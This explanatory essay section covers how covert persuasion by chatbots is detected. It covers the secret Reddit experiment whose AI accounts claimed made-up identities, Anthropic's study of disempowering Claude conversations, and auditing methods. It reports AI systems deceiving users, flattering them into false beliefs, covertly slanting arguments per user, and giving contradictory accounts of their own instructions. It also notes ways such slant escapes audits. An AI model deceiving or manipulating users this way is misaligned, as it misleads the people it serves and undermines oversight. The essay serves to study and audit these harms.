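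Unusually, the forum's users knew that the commenter was trying to change their minds, because they had asked for it. By awarding a delta, they reported that it had worked, so they were also aware of the effect, as far as anyone can be. But they didn't know who the commenter really was. One account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Readers who gave weight to that claim were relying on made-up experience.

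The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers on 17 March 2025 and told the forum's users on 26 April, more than five months after the first comments. Many people were angry that the researchers had experimented on them without consent, and the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports.

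The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems that users were unaware of the AI accounts. In their announcement, the moderators had to clarify that one of the forum's rules did not forbid people to discuss the fake accounts there, so the rules apparently discouraged users from accusing others of being fake in ordinary debates. A user who suspected an AI may have just stopped replying. The researchers said that Reddit's automated spam filters had hidden 21 of their 34 accounts from other users, according to a 404 Media report that Administrata reposted. But spam filters are not designed to detect persuasion, and Reddit told 404 Media that it had not known about the experiment.

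### Ratings from real conversations with Claude

Researchers can also search ordinary conversations for harmful influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, did this in *Who's in Charge?* with about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment* rather than hidden aims, meaning that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really hers, or act against her values.

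A small model first removed conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be an issue, such as those asking for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for disempowerment in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Other software grouped and summarised similar cases so that the researchers didn't have to read private chats. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, a loose standard that counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

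Anthropic, in its own summary, puts severe potential for false beliefs at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for borrowed value judgements at 1 in 2,100, and for actions at 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. In the severe cases about beliefs, the model typically confirmed what the user already suspected, such as persecution by colleagues or the government. Rates this low are sensitive to false alarms. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 in 2,600 harmless conversations as severe, half of the severe cases about beliefs would be mistakes.

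Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, such as by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, the user had done something that seemed to go against her own values. Many of these people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, typically making comments such as "It wasn't me".

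The researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have taken on a false belief, but below average where they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own.

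Nobody rated the same conversation twice, so the figures compare different conversations and probably different people. They can't show whether people like these conversations at the time and think worse of them later. The low ratings also follow partly from the method, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify harmful actions. They could identify a false belief without any sign of regret, and most users in those conversations went on believing. A person who realised that a belief was false would normally drop it, so those who still hold it have no reason to complain.

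### The cases that never come to light

Known cases of chatbot influence give a distorted picture because users are more likely to expose crude attempts than subtle ones. Suppose companies run 100 covert campaigns, 10 crude and 90 subtle, and users expose nine of each kind. The public hears of 18 campaigns, half of them crude, and the other 82 remain unknown. People may then wrongly conclude that covert influence is often clumsy and that users tend to catch it.

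The Grok and ChatGPT episodes became public because users noticed them, so they can't be evidence of how often users notice. They show only that users can notice an irrelevant answer or a sudden, extreme change in tone. The Reddit case became public because the researchers disclosed it, and users had apparently raised no alarm before then. One case can't establish a rate. A fair estimate would need many cases that become known whether or not users notice them, which experiments are designed to provide.

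Users may also stay silent because there was no influence, because they noticed it and didn't mind, or because they didn't know where to complain. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. They therefore think their rates of actual harm are probably too low, although classifier errors could also inflate them.

### Auditing what the chatbot writes

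Velez and colleagues conclude that outsiders can examine a chatbot's replies instead of relying on users to notice covert persuasion, because the persuasion has to appear somewhere in those replies. In their experiment, the replies were much clearer evidence than users' ratings. The covert assistant argued against a participant's view of basic income in an average of 1.2 conversations per person, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary assistant. That is a more than hundredfold difference, while users' ratings of the two assistants differed by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

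An auditor would write a set of questions and send each one several times to the chatbot and to a comparable one, such as an earlier version or a rival model. Readers or software would then mark the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. When a conversation gave it an opportunity, the covert assistant mentioned basic income about 11 per cent of the time. An auditor who sent it 100 suitable messages could expect about 11 mentions, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 100,000. A single user doesn't have a second chatbot for comparison or a reason to count the mentions.

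The same approach would probably have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release. Testers could have given it a hundred bad business plans and counted how many it praised. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

A simpler check is to read the system prompt, when it is available. Fortune (2025) reported that after ChatGPT's flattering update, a hacker compared what he said were the chatbot's instructions from before and after OpenAI withdrew the update. xAI has put Grok's system prompts online, according to The Decoder (2025). Reading the prompt would expose an added instruction, but not a slant the model had learned in training. Asking the chatbot about its instructions is not a reliable substitute. According to SpaceDaily, Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to discuss white genocide, but eWeek reported that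 when CNBC asked, Grok denied having been programmed to promote such ideas.

Audits can also raise false alarms, because an auditor who doesn't know the hidden aim must check many topics. A test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 50 topics in 1,000, though repeating it on those topics with new questions would remove most of the errors. Personalisation is harder to deal with. The covert assistant argued against basic income with 903 people and in favour of it with 519, so an auditor who looked only for an overall leaning would have seen much of the slant cancel out. The auditor would need to pose as users with different opinions. Comparing the chatbot with an earlier version would also miss a slant that had been there from the start.

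Some patterns are visible only across many replies. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments from the Reddit experiment after the forum's moderators had released them. In 43 per cent, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, and in 65 per cent it appealed to personal experience. Compared with human comments on the same forum, the AI comments appealed to authority more often and opposed the other person more. Someone who read only one of them would have seen just a stranger arguing confidently. But Jaidka and Ahmed knew which accounts to examine because the researchers who ran the experiment had admitted to it, and an auditor of a live forum would first have to find the AI accounts.

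Outside researchers also have limited access, because conversations with chatbots are private and a company could give known auditors a cleaner version of its chatbot. Anthropic has let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude, through a tool that protects users' privacy. This gives outsiders more access than publishing the company's own analyses would, but they still need the company's permission.

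Even a perfect audit would measure an assistant's slant, not the change in users' beliefs. If an auditor found that the assistant had begun to argue about basic income 100 times as often as before, they would have good reason to raise the alarm. But they could not have predicted from that finding that eight weeks of exposure would move opinion by a twentieth of a point.
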